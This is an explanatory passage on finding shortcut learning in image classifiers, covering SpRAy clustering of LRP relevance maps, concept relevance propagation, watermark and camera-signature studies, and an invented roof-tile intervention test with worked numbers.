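SpRAy normally handles one class at a time. The developer computes a relevance map for every image of the class and shrinks all the maps to the same small size. Lapuschkin and colleagues added up the relevance in each cell of a 20-by-20 grid, which turned every map into a list of 400 numbers. Grids of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 50 by 50 cells gave very similar results.

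Five invented maps with only two cells each are enough to show the remaining steps. The numbers are shares of the total relevance.

| Map | Centre of the image | Lower left corner |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% |
| B | 85% | 15% |
| C | 78% | 22% |
| D | 15% | 85% |
| E | 10% | 90% |

The next step links each map to its $k$ nearest neighbours, meaning the $k$ maps whose values differ least from its own. With $k = 1$, A and B link to each other, C links to B, and D and E link to each other. Links count in both directions, so B is also linked to C, even though C isn't B's nearest neighbour. The matrix $W$ records the links, with $w_{ij} = 1$ if maps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise.

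The graph Laplacian is $L = D - W$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the number of links of each map. For the five maps,

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix is useful because of what it does to a list of numbers $v$ with one number per map:

$$(Lv)_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,(v_i - v_j).$$

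Each entry of the result is the sum of the differences between a map's number and those of its neighbours. If all the maps in a group have the same number, and no links leave the group, every difference is zero. Such a list is an eigenvector of $L$ with eigenvalue 0. Each separate group adds one independent list of this kind, so the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups. The eigenvalues here are 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3, so there are two groups, {A, B, C} and {D, E}.

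In real data, a few links usually connect the groups. If a weak link with a weight of 0.1 joins C and D, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.08, 1.05, 2.05 and 3.02. Only the first is exactly zero, but the second is close to it. The large jump from the second to the third is called the eigengap, and the number of eigenvalues before it suggests how many groups there are.

The eigenvectors show which group each map belongs to. The eigenvector for the eigenvalue 0.08 has the values 1, 0.92 and 0.78 for A, B and C, and −1.30 and −1.40 for D and E. A clustering method such as k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of $k$ centres, can easily separate these numbers. A method such as t-SNE can also plot the maps in two dimensions, with similar maps close together, so that a person can see the groups and open the images in them.

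The eigengap disappears when groups overlap too much. Lapuschkin and colleagues demonstrate this with four artificial groups of numbers centred on 2, 4, 6 and 8. With a standard deviation of 0.2, exactly four eigenvalues are zero. At 0.4, the gap after the fourth eigenvalue is still clear, but at 0.8 it no longer indicates the correct number of groups.

For photographs, they used a normalised Laplacian,

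$$L_{\text{sym}} = D^{-1/2}\,L\,D^{-1/2},$$

which makes the eigenvalues of classes with different numbers of images comparable. They set $k$ to the logarithm of the number of images, so a class of 500 images would get about six neighbours per map.

Delzer and Bender note that the original paper gives no reason for choosing spectral clustering over simpler methods. A likely reason is that k-means on its own favours compact groups, while spectral clustering uses a graph of neighbours and can find groups of any shape.

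### Four groups of horse maps

The Fisher vector classifier's relevance maps for the horse photographs with the source tag fell into four groups. In one group, the relevance was on the horse and rider, and in another it was on wooden hurdles and other parts of a riding competition. In the other two, it was on the source tag, with portrait photographs in one group and landscape photographs in the other. The source tag shortcut was split across two groups, presumably because the tag's position in the shrunken map depends on the shape of the photograph. A person has to recognize that both groups show the same shortcut.

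Lapuschkin and colleagues repeated the analysis on the photographs and on the neural network's relevance maps of the same images. Both times, the largest gap between eigenvalues came right after the first, which indicates a single group. So the tag groups reflected how the Fisher vector classifier used the photographs, and clustering the photographs alone would not have revealed them.

They also ranked all 20 classes by their second eigenvalue, which is small when a class nearly splits into separate groups. For the Fisher vector classifier, horses came first and boats second, with a noticeable gap before cars in third. Manual inspection had already revealed that the classifier relied on tags for horses and water for boats, so this ranking only tests whether the method finds known shortcuts.

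Comparing the accuracy of the Fisher vector classifier and the network would not have singled out the horse and boat classes. The largest differences were on birds, dogs and sheep.

Comparing performance on images with and without a feature can also be misleading about whether a model relies on that feature. Both models recognised horses more reliably in photographs with hurdles, but the network's relevance was on the horses and the riders' knees, not the hurdles. The pose could explain the network's better results, because photographs with hurdles often show a horse from the front in mid-jump.

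Clustering relevance maps also worked better than clustering inputs on recordings of Atari games. In a recording of Breakout, clustering the frames themselves produced many small groups, mostly of consecutive frames. Clustering the relevance maps produced two or three larger groups that matched phases of the game, such as the early phase, when the wall is mostly intact, and the late phase, when the ball is above it.

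### The padding around aeroplane photographs

The neural network had its own shortcut, which the researchers had missed when they looked through its maps for all 20 classes. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers shrank the longer side of each training photograph to 256 pixels and filled the rest of the square by repeating the pixels at the edge. For a landscape photograph of an aeroplane in the sky, this usually adds plain blue strips at the top and bottom.

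The eigenvalues of the network's aeroplane maps had several unusually large gaps. One small group contained maps with strong relevance along the top and bottom edges, all from photographs with clear sky. Clustering the photographs themselves also separated aeroplanes in the sky from aeroplanes on the ground, but only the relevance maps showed that the padding mattered.

To test this, Lapuschkin and colleagues made the aeroplane photographs square in five other ways and compared the average "aeroplane" score with that for the usual padding:

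- Random noise in the strips lowered the score most.
- Strips of a single random colour lowered it less than noise did.
- Mirroring the photograph at its edges, or cropping it to a square, also lowered the score.
- Sky-blue strips lowered it only slightly, and in both of the examples shown they raised it a little.

Noise could have disrupted the network for other reasons, although the relevance in the middle of the images hardly changed. The results on photographs without aeroplanes are more convincing. Plain strips of a suitable colour raised their "aeroplane" score, while strips with more structure lowered it. The effect was stronger for about 3,800 landscape photographs, which need strips at the top and bottom, than for about 900 portrait photographs, which need them at the sides. This fits the explanation, because a camera pointing at the sky leaves out the ground and rooftops.

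The network used the padding only as additional evidence for an aeroplane, alongside a valid strategy. The ratio of relevance outside the object boxes to relevance inside them was low for this class, so it didn't reveal the shortcut. Such a shortcut is easy to overlook in single maps because most of the relevance is where it should be. Lapuschkin and colleagues warn that it could still cause many false alarms if someone pointed a camera at an empty sky.

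### Ranking the classes of ImageNet

A person can easily read 20 sets of eigenvalues, but ImageNet has 1,000 classes and more than a million images. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* extends SpRAy to datasets of this size by automatically choosing which classes to inspect.

Each map has one value in each of the $q$ eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. These $q$ values summarize the map, and the values for all the maps make up the spectral embedding. The original SpRAy computed its t-SNE pictures from the links between maps. The extended version computes them from the spectral embedding, which the clustering also uses, so the groups visible in the pictures closely match the clusters.

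The program then clusters each class several times, with different numbers of groups, and scores how well separated the groups are. The score comes from Fisher discriminant analysis, which compares the scatter between groups with the scatter inside them:

$$S^{(b)} = \sum_{k} (\mu_k - \mu)(\mu_k - \mu)^\top, \qquad S^{(w)} = \sum_{k}\sum_{i \in k} (x_i - \mu_k)(x_i - \mu_k)^\top.$$

Here $x_i$ is the description of map $i$, $\mu_k$ is the mean of group $k$, and $\mu$ is the mean of all the maps. A class's final score, $\tau$, is the average over all its clusterings.

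In an invented example, two classes have six maps each, and each map is a single number. In the first class, the numbers are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Splitting them in the middle gives a scatter of 4.5 between the groups and 4 within them, a ratio of about 1.1. In the second class, the numbers are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.0. The same split gives a scatter of 11.52 between the groups and 0.04 within them, a ratio of 288, so a developer should inspect the second class first.

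A high score means only that the model treats some images of a class very differently from others. A network that recognises some ships by their sails and others by their wheelhouse could get a high score even though both strategies are legitimate. The ranking reduces the number of classes to look at, but someone who knows the task still has to judge whether any of the groups reflect a shortcut.

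*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* compares this with Spectral Signature, a method for detecting backdoors, which are marks that an attacker adds to training images along with a false label. Spectral Signature uses the network's activations instead of relevances. It finds the direction in which the activations of a class vary most and flags the images that lie furthest along it. Backdoor images stand out because they usually show an object from another class. A horse photograph with a source tag still shows a horse, so it fits in with the rest of its class. The tag also influences the prediction less than a backdoor mark does, because the network can use the animal as well. The paper therefore considers natural shortcuts harder to detect than backdoors.

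### Separating features that overlap

Clustering pixel maps works best when the shortcut occupies its own region of the image. In a tissue image, hospital-specific colour covers the same pixels as the cells, so a network that relies on colour could produce nearly the same map as one that relies on cells.

The developer can use hidden layers to separate them. A convolutional layer consists of channels, each with its own set of weights. One channel might respond to purple areas and another to large cell nuclei. LRP assigns relevance to every neuron on its way back to the pixels, so the developer can stop at a hidden layer and add up the relevance within each channel.

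Suppose two tissue images both get a "cancer" score of 10 and have identical pixel maps. In the first, the purple channel has a relevance of 8 and the nuclei channel 2, and in the second these values are reversed. Clustering the pixel maps would put the two images together, but clustering the channel relevances would separate them.

Lists of channel relevances are hard for a person to interpret, because they don't show where in the image the feature is. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) produces a map for selected channels. It runs LRP back to the chosen layer, sets the relevance of all other channels to zero, and continues to the pixels with the usual rules. If $\theta$ is the set of selected neurons, the next step down is

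$$R_i(x \mid \theta) = \sum_{j \in \theta} \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j.$$

The two-pixel network with a horse pixel and a tag pixel shows the effect. Its ordinary map under the basic rule is (3, 1). If each hidden neuron counts as a channel, the map for $h_1$ alone is (1, 2) and the map for $h_2$ alone is (2, −1). These sum to the ordinary map because each backward step only adds up shares. The tag's relevance of 1 in the ordinary map hides that the tag supports the prediction through $h_1$ and opposes it through $h_2$.

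According to Delzer and Bender, deeper layers often represent complex features more clearly and in separate channels, which can improve the clusters. Hidden-layer relevances should also be less affected by the convergence that Sixt and colleagues described, since they pass through fewer layers. But CRP relies on each channel standing for one recognisable feature. If a channel responds to both purple stain and large nuclei, its map will mix the two.

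To combine the two methods, a developer can cluster all the images by their channel relevances, find the channels in which a suspicious group differs from the rest, and compute CRP maps for those channels. The maps show where the feature is in the images.

### How accurately clustering labels a dataset

The horse and aeroplane examples show that SpRAy can find a shortcut, but many methods for correcting a model also require labels showing which images contain the confounder. Delzer and Bender tested whether SpRAy can supply these labels.

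They used five datasets, four of which were the smiling, blond, tissue and follicle images from their comparison of validation and test accuracy. The fifth, called Squares, had artificial 64-by-64-pixel images of a small red square on a grey background. The network had to classify the square as bright or dark, and the confounder was the brightness of the background.

All the datasets except the follicles came in two versions, making nine variants. Each version had 1,000 images, 800 for training and 200 for validation, with 500 in each class. In the symmetric version, the confounder matched the class in 98% of the images, which left two rare groups of ten images each. In the asymmetric version, one class was split evenly and the other 98 to 2, which left a single rare group of ten.

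Delzer and Bender trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on each variant and computed relevances with CRP at various layers. They then tried four automatic clustering methods on the spectral embeddings and also grouped the images by hand using ViRelAy, a program for browsing relevance maps and marking groups on a plot.

The table shows how many images SpRAy assigned to the rare groups and how many of these assignments were correct, calculated from the percentages that Delzer and Bender report.

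| Variant | Confounder | Images assigned to rare groups | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | Background brightness | 10 and 11 | 10 and 9 |
| Squares, asymmetric | Background brightness | 9 | 9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | Watermark opacity | 30 and 12 | 6 and 7 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | Watermark opacity | No usable labels | – |
| Tissue, symmetric | Hospital colour | 11, in one class only | 8 |
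| Tissue, asymmetric | Hospital colour | 11 | 9 |
| Blond, both versions | Gender | No usable labels | – |
| Follicles | Follicle size | 92 and 145 | 70 and 92 |

The labels were nearly perfect for background brightness, which is simple and covers most of the image. They were much worse for watermark opacity, where only 6 of the 30 images in one group (20%) belonged there. Gender, which a network has to infer from many features such as hair, beard and make-up, yielded no usable labels. Labels for the common groups were mostly accurate, but in the asymmetric tissue variant only 71% and 65% were right in the two evenly split groups of healthy samples. The follicle results are harder to assess because the paper's text and table give different group sizes.

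The group of 30 is a poor set of labels for correcting a model, because only 20% of its images are correct. But it contains 6 of the 10 images that a developer would want to find, while 30 images chosen at random from the same class would contain fewer than one on average. Someone browsing the group would have a fair chance of noticing the bold watermarks.

The poor result for the watermark surprised Delzer and Bender, since SpRAy's best-known success was also finding a watermark. But that watermark, a source tag, was either present or absent, and about a fifth of the horse photographs had it. In the smiling dataset, every photograph had a watermark, its opacity varied continuously, and only 2% of each class had the unusual opacity. Single maps from this network showed its reliance on the watermark quite clearly, so reading a few of them would have been enough to find this shortcut.

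The proportion of affected images probably matters a lot. In another example, half of the images of the digit 0 were red and all other digits in the dataset were white. The maps of the zeros formed two distinct groups, one for colour and one for shape.

Some of SpRAy's apparent failures may have revealed other shortcuts. In the tissue images, it grouped a few samples with a black bar across part of the picture. All of them were healthy, so the bar was another possible shortcut. In the blond dataset, the groups often followed the colour of the background. Delzer and Bender had no labels for these features and did not investigate them further. Their figures measure how well SpRAy recovered a confounder they had chosen, and may underestimate how useful it is for finding unknown ones.

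In another respect, the figures are optimistic, because Delzer and Bender knew the confounder and adjusted the settings extensively until the groups looked right. They doubt that a developer who didn't know about it could have obtained the same labels.

Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels. Of the four methods, only DBSCAN, which looks for dense regions separated by sparse ones, sometimes gave acceptable groups. The poor results were probably due to the extreme difference in group size, with ten images in one group and 490 in the other. Marking groups by hand on a plot worked much better. On one class of Squares, the hand-marked groups matched the true labels almost perfectly, although k-means had failed there.

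The choice of layer affected the results more than any other setting. For Squares, a middle layer separated bright and dark backgrounds better than the penultimate layer did. One of the last two layers before the output usually worked best for the follicles, the symmetric smiling variant, and the asymmetric tissue variant. The clarity of the heatmaps did not predict the quality of the groups. Readable maps of the face photographs often gave poor groups, while rather ugly maps of Squares gave excellent ones. The maps within a group need to resemble one another and differ from those in other groups, whether or not a person can read them.

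Correction methods usually worked less well with these labels than with the true ones. But Delzer and Bender know of no broadly suitable alternative to SpRAy except labelling by hand. Other researchers are trying to develop one. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) also use interpretability methods to detect spurious behaviour in medical models and the data associated with it.

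### Comparing groups from several attribution methods

Groups based only on LRP maps could partly reflect the choice of propagation rules. *ReMoDEx* (Pathak, Chaubey and Gupta, 2026) reduces this risk by repeating the clustering with LRP, Grad-CAM++, integrated gradients and occlusion, which covers parts of the image and measures how the prediction changes. For each method, it makes relevance maps for a chosen class, converts them to a standard form, groups similar ones, and checks where in the image each group's relevance lies.

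They applied it to a VGG-16 classifier that sorts chest images into COVID-19, viral pneumonia, lung opacity and normal. The classifier had a test accuracy of 86.27% and an AUC of 0.9624. All four attribution methods led to the same two main groups. In one, the relevance was in the middle of the chest, and in the other, at the borders and corners of the image.

The agreement is useful evidence, particularly because occlusion sends nothing backwards through the network, so it can't share LRP's convergence problem. Pathak and colleagues also masked the central or outer regions and found that the confidence and the predicted class changed. This shows that the outer regions affect predictions, but not that they contain a shortcut, because masking the centre changed predictions too and a mask can disturb a network simply by looking unusual. They therefore describe the border group as a sign of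 possible shortcut learning. A developer would still need to find out what is in those corners, such as printed letters, the edge of a scanner plate or part of a lung.

### Settings and signs of failure

The settings in the two SpRAy studies are a reasonable place to start.

| Setting | Starting value | When to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Map size | 20 by 20, adding up relevance in each cell | Use a finer grid if the suspected feature is close to the object |
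| Neighbours per map | Logarithm of the number of images | Keep it below the size of the smallest group worth finding |
| Layer | Penultimate | Also try a middle layer for simple features such as brightness |
| t-SNE perplexity (roughly, the number of neighbours it considers) | 10 to 70 | Compare several values |
| UMAP neighbours | 5 to 60 | Compare several values |

The number of neighbours matters most for rare shortcuts. If eight images in a class have a source tag and each map links to its 20 nearest neighbours, every tagged image must link to at least 13 untagged ones, so the group merges with the rest of the class. Dividing each map by its total relevance also helps, since the maps may otherwise cluster by prediction confidence.

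UMAP is an alternative to t-SNE for plotting the maps in two dimensions. Delzer and Bender found that it usually separates the groups more sharply, but also tends to break up the largest group. A developer who doesn't know how many strategies to expect could mistake the pieces for different strategies. In t-SNE plots, the images often formed a continuous band, ordered by the value of the confounder. Groups that appear in both plots and at several settings are more reliable than a group that appears only once.

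The developer should run the same analysis on the images themselves. If the same groups appear, they may reflect different scenes rather than different strategies used by the model. The groups may also follow a feature's position instead of its identity, as they did with the portrait and landscape tags. Summing each channel's relevance over the whole image avoids this because it discards position.

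If the eigenvalues rise without a gap, the analysis has not found separate groups. The model may be using a single strategy, or its strategies may overlap too much to separate. A single strategy can still be a shortcut. In the tissue experiment by Hägele and colleagues, every cancer patch had the same small coloured square in the corner. All the maps would highlight that corner, so clustering would find no unusual group. A developer should therefore read a few maps from the largest group even when nothing in the class stands out.

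## Testing whether a highlighted region is a shortcut, and finding what the maps miss

When a group of relevance maps highlights the same corner, that corner may contain a shortcut, a suppressor, or something that merely stands out in the photograph. A model can also rely on a shortcut that none of its maps show. A developer therefore needs other evidence before changing the model or declaring it sound.

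### Watermarks the model never learned

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether attribution methods can distinguish a watermark that a model relies on from one that it doesn't. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the dataset. In the class-linked version, the watermark, a translucent white logo, appeared on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs. In the balanced version, it appeared on half of each class. The third version was watermark-free.

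They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points. The table shows the average AUC on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Training images | Class-linked test images | Balanced test images | Watermark-free test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-linked | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
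| Watermark-free | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The class-linked models had learned the shortcut, since their AUC fell from 92 to 79 when the watermark stopped predicting the class. The balanced models performed about equally well on all three test sets.

Clark and colleagues then explained every model's predictions on the same test images, with and without the watermark. They used five attribution methods, including LRP with the epsilon rule and with the alpha-beta rule ($\alpha = 2$). For each map, they calculated the relative importance of the watermark. This is the ratio that Lapuschkin and colleagues used for the tunnel in Breakout, except that it ignores the sign of the relevance. A value of 2 means that a watermark pixel has twice the relevance of an average pixel.

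| Training images | Epsilon, with watermark | Epsilon, without | Alpha-beta, with watermark | Alpha-beta, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-linked | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Balanced | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Watermark-free | 2.2 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 1.1 |

The watermark stood out in every model's maps, most strongly in those of models trained on images without it. An edge detector, which uses no model, scored 1.7 with the watermark and 1.1 without it.

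Across the five methods, whether the test image had a watermark explained 45 to 67% of the variation in relative importance. Whether the training data was class-linked or balanced explained only 2 to 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly reflect how strongly something stands out in the image (its salience) and only slightly reflect what the model learned.

The 2 to 3% figure makes the maps look slightly worse than they are, because it pools images with and without the watermark. Without a watermark, the region where it would be gets little relevance from any model, so the models can hardly differ on half of the data. On watermarked images alone, the reported standard errors imply that the class-linked and balanced models differ by about one standard deviation under the alpha-beta rule, and by slightly less under the epsilon rule.

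The difference is real, but it would not help much in judging a single map. Even someone who knew the typical values for both kinds of model and chose the best cut-off would misjudge about three maps in ten, and a developer with only one model doesn't know either set of values.

### Brightness and the choice of rule

Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the colour encoding inverted, so that low numbers stood for bright pixels. The pictures were the same, and the models' AUC hardly changed. But under LRP's epsilon rule, the watermarked area now had less relevance with the watermark than without it. Under the alpha-beta rule, the watermark still raised the area's relevance, at least in the class-linked and watermark-free models.

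With a small $\epsilon$, the epsilon rule gives nearly the same result as multiplying each pixel's value by the gradient, so the result depends on whether bright pixels are stored as high or low numbers. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 on a pixel with a brightness of 0.9, so the pixel contributes 0.9. Inverted encoding stores the same pixel as 0.1, and an equivalent neuron has a weight of −1 and a bias of 1. The neuron's output is still 0.9, but the pixel now contributes −0.1 and the bias contributes 1.

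The bounded-pixel rule doesn't have this problem. With bounds of 0 and 1, the pixel's term is 0.9 in the original encoding and 0.1·(−1) − 1·(−1) = 0.9 in the inverted one. Clark and colleagues used default settings and did not report testing this rule, so a better choice of rule might have prevented the reversal. It might still not have prevented the false alarm, since the alpha-beta rule highlighted the watermark under both encodings.

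Their other experiment used lightness, which has no particular position in the image. They took 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles and separated each into hue, lightness and saturation. In the class-linked version, they darkened half the animal photographs and brightened half the vehicle photographs. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. In a baseline version, they left the lightness unchanged.

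The class-linked models' AUC fell from 96.8 to 64.3 on balanced images, a larger drop than in the watermark experiment. But the share of importance that LRP gave to the lightness channel depended mostly on the brightness of the test image, rising for brightened images and falling for darkened ones, whichever version the model had trained on. Darkening was as informative as brightening in the class-linked data, so if the maps showed what those models had learned, the share should not differ so much between the two. The gap between bright and dark images was wider for the class-linked models, especially under the alpha-beta rule, so training did have some effect.

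### How much the false alarms count against LRP

A fair criticism of the watermark study is that it discards the sign of the relevance. A watermark that the model uses as evidence for "dog" should get positive relevance in a map of the "dog" score, while one that the model subtracts to recover the fur underneath might get a mixture of positive and negative relevance. Adding up signed relevance over the whole watermark might therefore separate the models better, but Clark and colleagues did not test this. The sign alone also cannot identify a suppressor, since the shaded wall in the roof-tile example had negative relevance too.

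A defender of LRP could also reply that an unfamiliar watermark does affect the prediction, as it did for the watermark-free models. Their AUC fell from 89.8 to 87.1 when half of each class had a watermark, and to 84.7 when most of the watermarks were on dogs. The larger drop suggests that the logo pushed predictions away from "dog". The maps correctly showed that the logo mattered, and a developer's only mistake would be to conclude that the model had learned a shortcut.

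The reply is less convincing for the balanced models, whose AUC hardly changed with the watermarks. The logo still got 1.7 times the average relevance. These models may use some of the watermark's pixels to cancel large contributions from others. The map would then correctly show that the model uses the watermark, but not how little the watermark changes the prediction. Clark and colleagues point out that "correcting" such a model would be unnecessary and could make it worse.

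The study also questions LRP's best-known success, the source tag on horse photographs. It describes that finding as a highlighted watermark combined with a known link between the watermark and the class. But Lapuschkin and colleagues also tested edited photographs, so their conclusion about the classifier stands. Salience also can't explain why a neural network's maps of the same photographs highlighted the horse and rider instead of the tag, although the network and the classifier were very different kinds of model. A highlighted watermark is still not sufficient evidence on its own.

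Other attribution methods raise similar false alarms. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a hospital tag to hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They compared maps from models that relied on the tag with maps from models that did not. They tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (an average of gradients over noisy copies of the image), integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, but not LRP.

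They used SSIM to measure how closely each map matched an ideal map that marked only the tag. On hand X-rays, the plain gradient scored 0.65 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.56 for the model that didn't. On the dog photographs, it scored 0.71 and 0.76 respectively, so the map matched the ideal more closely for the model that didn't rely on the tag. Binder and colleagues showed that SSIM is a crude measure, but these results make it unlikely that switching from LRP to one of these methods would solve the problem.

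### Shortcuts with no particular location

A change in lightness or a camera's signature covers the whole image, as hospital-specific colour does in tissue images. A relevance map may therefore look sensible even when the model's decision depends on such a feature.

Some shortcuts, such as camera signatures, are invisible to people. *Camera Bias in a Fine Grained Classification Task* (2020) studied networks trained to identify the manufacturer of an object in a photograph. When each manufacturer's products tended to appear in pictures from particular cameras, the networks used the camera's signature to predict the manufacturer. They did poorly on images where that pairing didn't hold.

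Networks trained to identify which camera took a photo could do so from random patches of 32 by 32 pixels, even patches containing only faint texture. This texture could come from tiny differences between a sensor's pixels or from processing inside the camera, such as sharpening and compression. The paper concludes by elimination that the processing is the more likely source.

Similar links exist in the large datasets used to pretrain many models. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, examined about 40 million internet images that still had their camera data. Photographs with captions about football tended to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, and pictures of birds differed from pictures of kitchens in exposure time.

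To test whether a link between an image's class and its JPEG settings causes shortcuts, researchers recompressed ImageNet images with 22 combinations of settings. They assigned one combination to each class and varied how often the class's images used it instead of a random one. The stronger the link, the better the networks' internal representations revealed the compression settings, and the more those settings interfered with recognising the object. The representations also became better at revealing traces the networks had not trained on, such as resizing and camera make.

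When the link between class and compression was strong, accuracy fell on the original test images but rose on test images that had the same link. An ordinary random split would have shown only the rise.

LRP can help find some of these shortcuts if the developer changes what it assigns relevance to. The frequency step that Kauffmann and colleagues added to their defect detector separated fine detail from coarse shapes, and channel relevances can separate colour from texture. But the developer can only choose the right step if they suspect that the shortcut lies in the fine detail or the colour. A more direct test is to change the whole image, for example by recompressing it or shifting its colours, and see whether the prediction changes.

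### Shortcuts that are absent or unsuspected

The watermark study also shows how a local shortcut can escape notice. On images without the logo, the area where it would have been had a relative importance of 1.2 under the epsilon rule and 1.0 under the alpha-beta rule for the class-linked models, almost the same as the 1.2 and 1.1 for the watermark-free models. The missing logo was still informative for the class-linked models, since most images without it showed cats. A developer who looked only at images without the logo would have had no reason to suspect a shortcut.

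In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) searched the training images instead. They added a red square to the training photographs of sheep, then trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows. On test photographs without the square, the network often mistook sheep for cows. A Grad-CAM map of one of these errors highlighted the sheep, which did not reveal the cause.

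Their method first looks for the training images that most influenced the prediction. For a training image and a test image, it compares the changes to the weights that would reduce the error on each:

$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}},\ \nabla_\theta L_{\text{test}}\big).$$

Here $L$ is the error on an image and $\nabla_\theta L$ is its gradient with respect to the network's weights. If $S$ is high, a training step on the training image would also reduce the error on the test image. The method then calculates how $S$ changes with each pixel of the training image and shows the result as a heatmap. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images showed sheep with the red square, and the heatmaps highlighted the square.

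Bacha and George also checked these heatmaps on small photographs of ten kinds of object. They kept the 20% of a training image's pixels that the heatmap ranked highest, replaced the rest with average values, and trained the network on the result for one step. The error on the test image fell by 0.078 on average, but rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20% instead. The heatmaps therefore contain useful information, but a person still has to notice the square and realise it doesn't belong there.

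People may not notice such a feature even when a map shows it. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Each participant saw the classifier's predictions, either alone or with one kind of explanation. Only some participants knew about the possible shortcuts.

On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), participants without explanations gave the shortcut model a median of 4. Those with SmoothGrad maps gave it a median of 3, whether or not they knew about the shortcuts. The maps made them more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the model. Only the group that knew about the shortcuts and used TCAV rejected it, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines with example images.

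The methods were worst at detecting a blurred background, and struggled even when the researchers knew about it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanation methods may help detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing different kinds of explanation on this task.

### A confirmation test

An intervention test can show whether a model relies on a suspected feature. The developer adds, removes or alters the feature and measures how the prediction changes. In the invented roof-tile factory, suppose the relevance maps highlight the yellow ruler. The staff pick 200 cracked and 200 intact tiles that the model has never seen. They photograph each tile with and without the ruler, keeping the camera, lighting and position the same.

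They also photograph each tile with a strip of bright green card in place of the ruler. If any unfamiliar object disturbs the model, the card should too. Finally, they train a control model of the same design on photographs in which the ruler is equally common beside cracked and intact tiles.

The main measure follows the "spurious score" of Adebayo and colleagues. It starts with the tiles that the model labels "intact" without the ruler, and counts how many of them switch to "cracked" when the ruler appears. Before seeing any results, the staff decide to call the ruler a shortcut if two conditions hold:

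1. The audited model's switching rate for the ruler is at least 10 percentage points higher than its rate for the card and the control model's rate for the ruler.
2. The audited model's worst group accuracy is at least 10 points lower than the control model's.

| Group of 200 photographs | Audited model | Control model |
|---|---|---|
| Cracked, with ruler | 98% | 93% |
| Cracked, without ruler | 61% | 91% |
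| Intact, with ruler | 58% | 92% |
| Intact, without ruler | 97% | 94% |
| Average group accuracy | 78.5% | 92.5% |

Without the ruler, the audited model labels 272 tiles "intact", 194 of them correctly and 78 wrongly. With the ruler, it labels 120 tiles "intact". If no tile switches the other way, 152 of the 272 (56%) have switched to "cracked". The green card makes 11 of the 272 switch (4%). In the control model, the ruler makes 8 of 206 tiles switch (4%).

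The difference in switching rates is 52 points, far more than the sampling error of about 6 points, and the worst-group accuracy is 33 points lower than the control model's. Both conditions hold, so the ruler is a shortcut. The relevance maps were used only to choose what to test.

The control model also helps rule out a suppressor. If the staff covered the patch of wall that shows the depth of the shadow, both models would probably make more mistakes, because the wall is useful even when the ruler is balanced. If the ruler often changed both models' predictions, that would probably be because it hides part of the tile or disrupts networks of this design.

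Group accuracies need a control for a similar reason. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of landbirds and waterbirds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. With balanced backgrounds, the network recognised 98% of the landbirds but only 83 to 84% of the waterbirds, so waterbirds were harder even without a shortcut. When only 5% of the waterbirds in the training data had a land background, accuracy on that group fell from 84% to 46%. This 38-point drop measures the shortcut's effect better than the gap between waterbirds and landbirds does.

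The right threshold depends on how much harm an error would do. Adebayo and colleagues called a model "spurious" if its score was above 0.85 and "normal" if it was below 0.1, because they wanted clear cases for an experiment. The factory's model scores 0.56, which fits neither description, but it rejects 42% of intact tiles when a ruler is beside them. Changes in the class scores are also worth recording, because a weak shortcut, such as the padding around aeroplane photographs, can shift the score of every image but change few labels.

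Taking new photographs is not always possible. Editing an existing image is easier, but a pasted object can have unnatural edges, and removing an object leaves a gap to fill. Pasting in a second, neutral object the same way helps reveal such problems. For a camera signature, a matched pair consists of photographs of the same object taken with two cameras.

Balanced training data may also be scarce. Developers can discard images until the groups are equal in size, but a smaller training set can itself lower accuracy. To separate this effect from the effect of balancing, they can train another model on a random subset of the original data of the same size.

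### Auditing regions, neurons and concepts

Some recent audits include a comparison like this in the analysis of the trained model. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) look for the image regions where a model uses a known attribute, such as the patient's sex. They compare the audited model with a reference model trained on balanced data and with an attribute model trained to predict the attribute. In the main experiments, they use LRP for ResNet-50 and a version of LRP for transformers.

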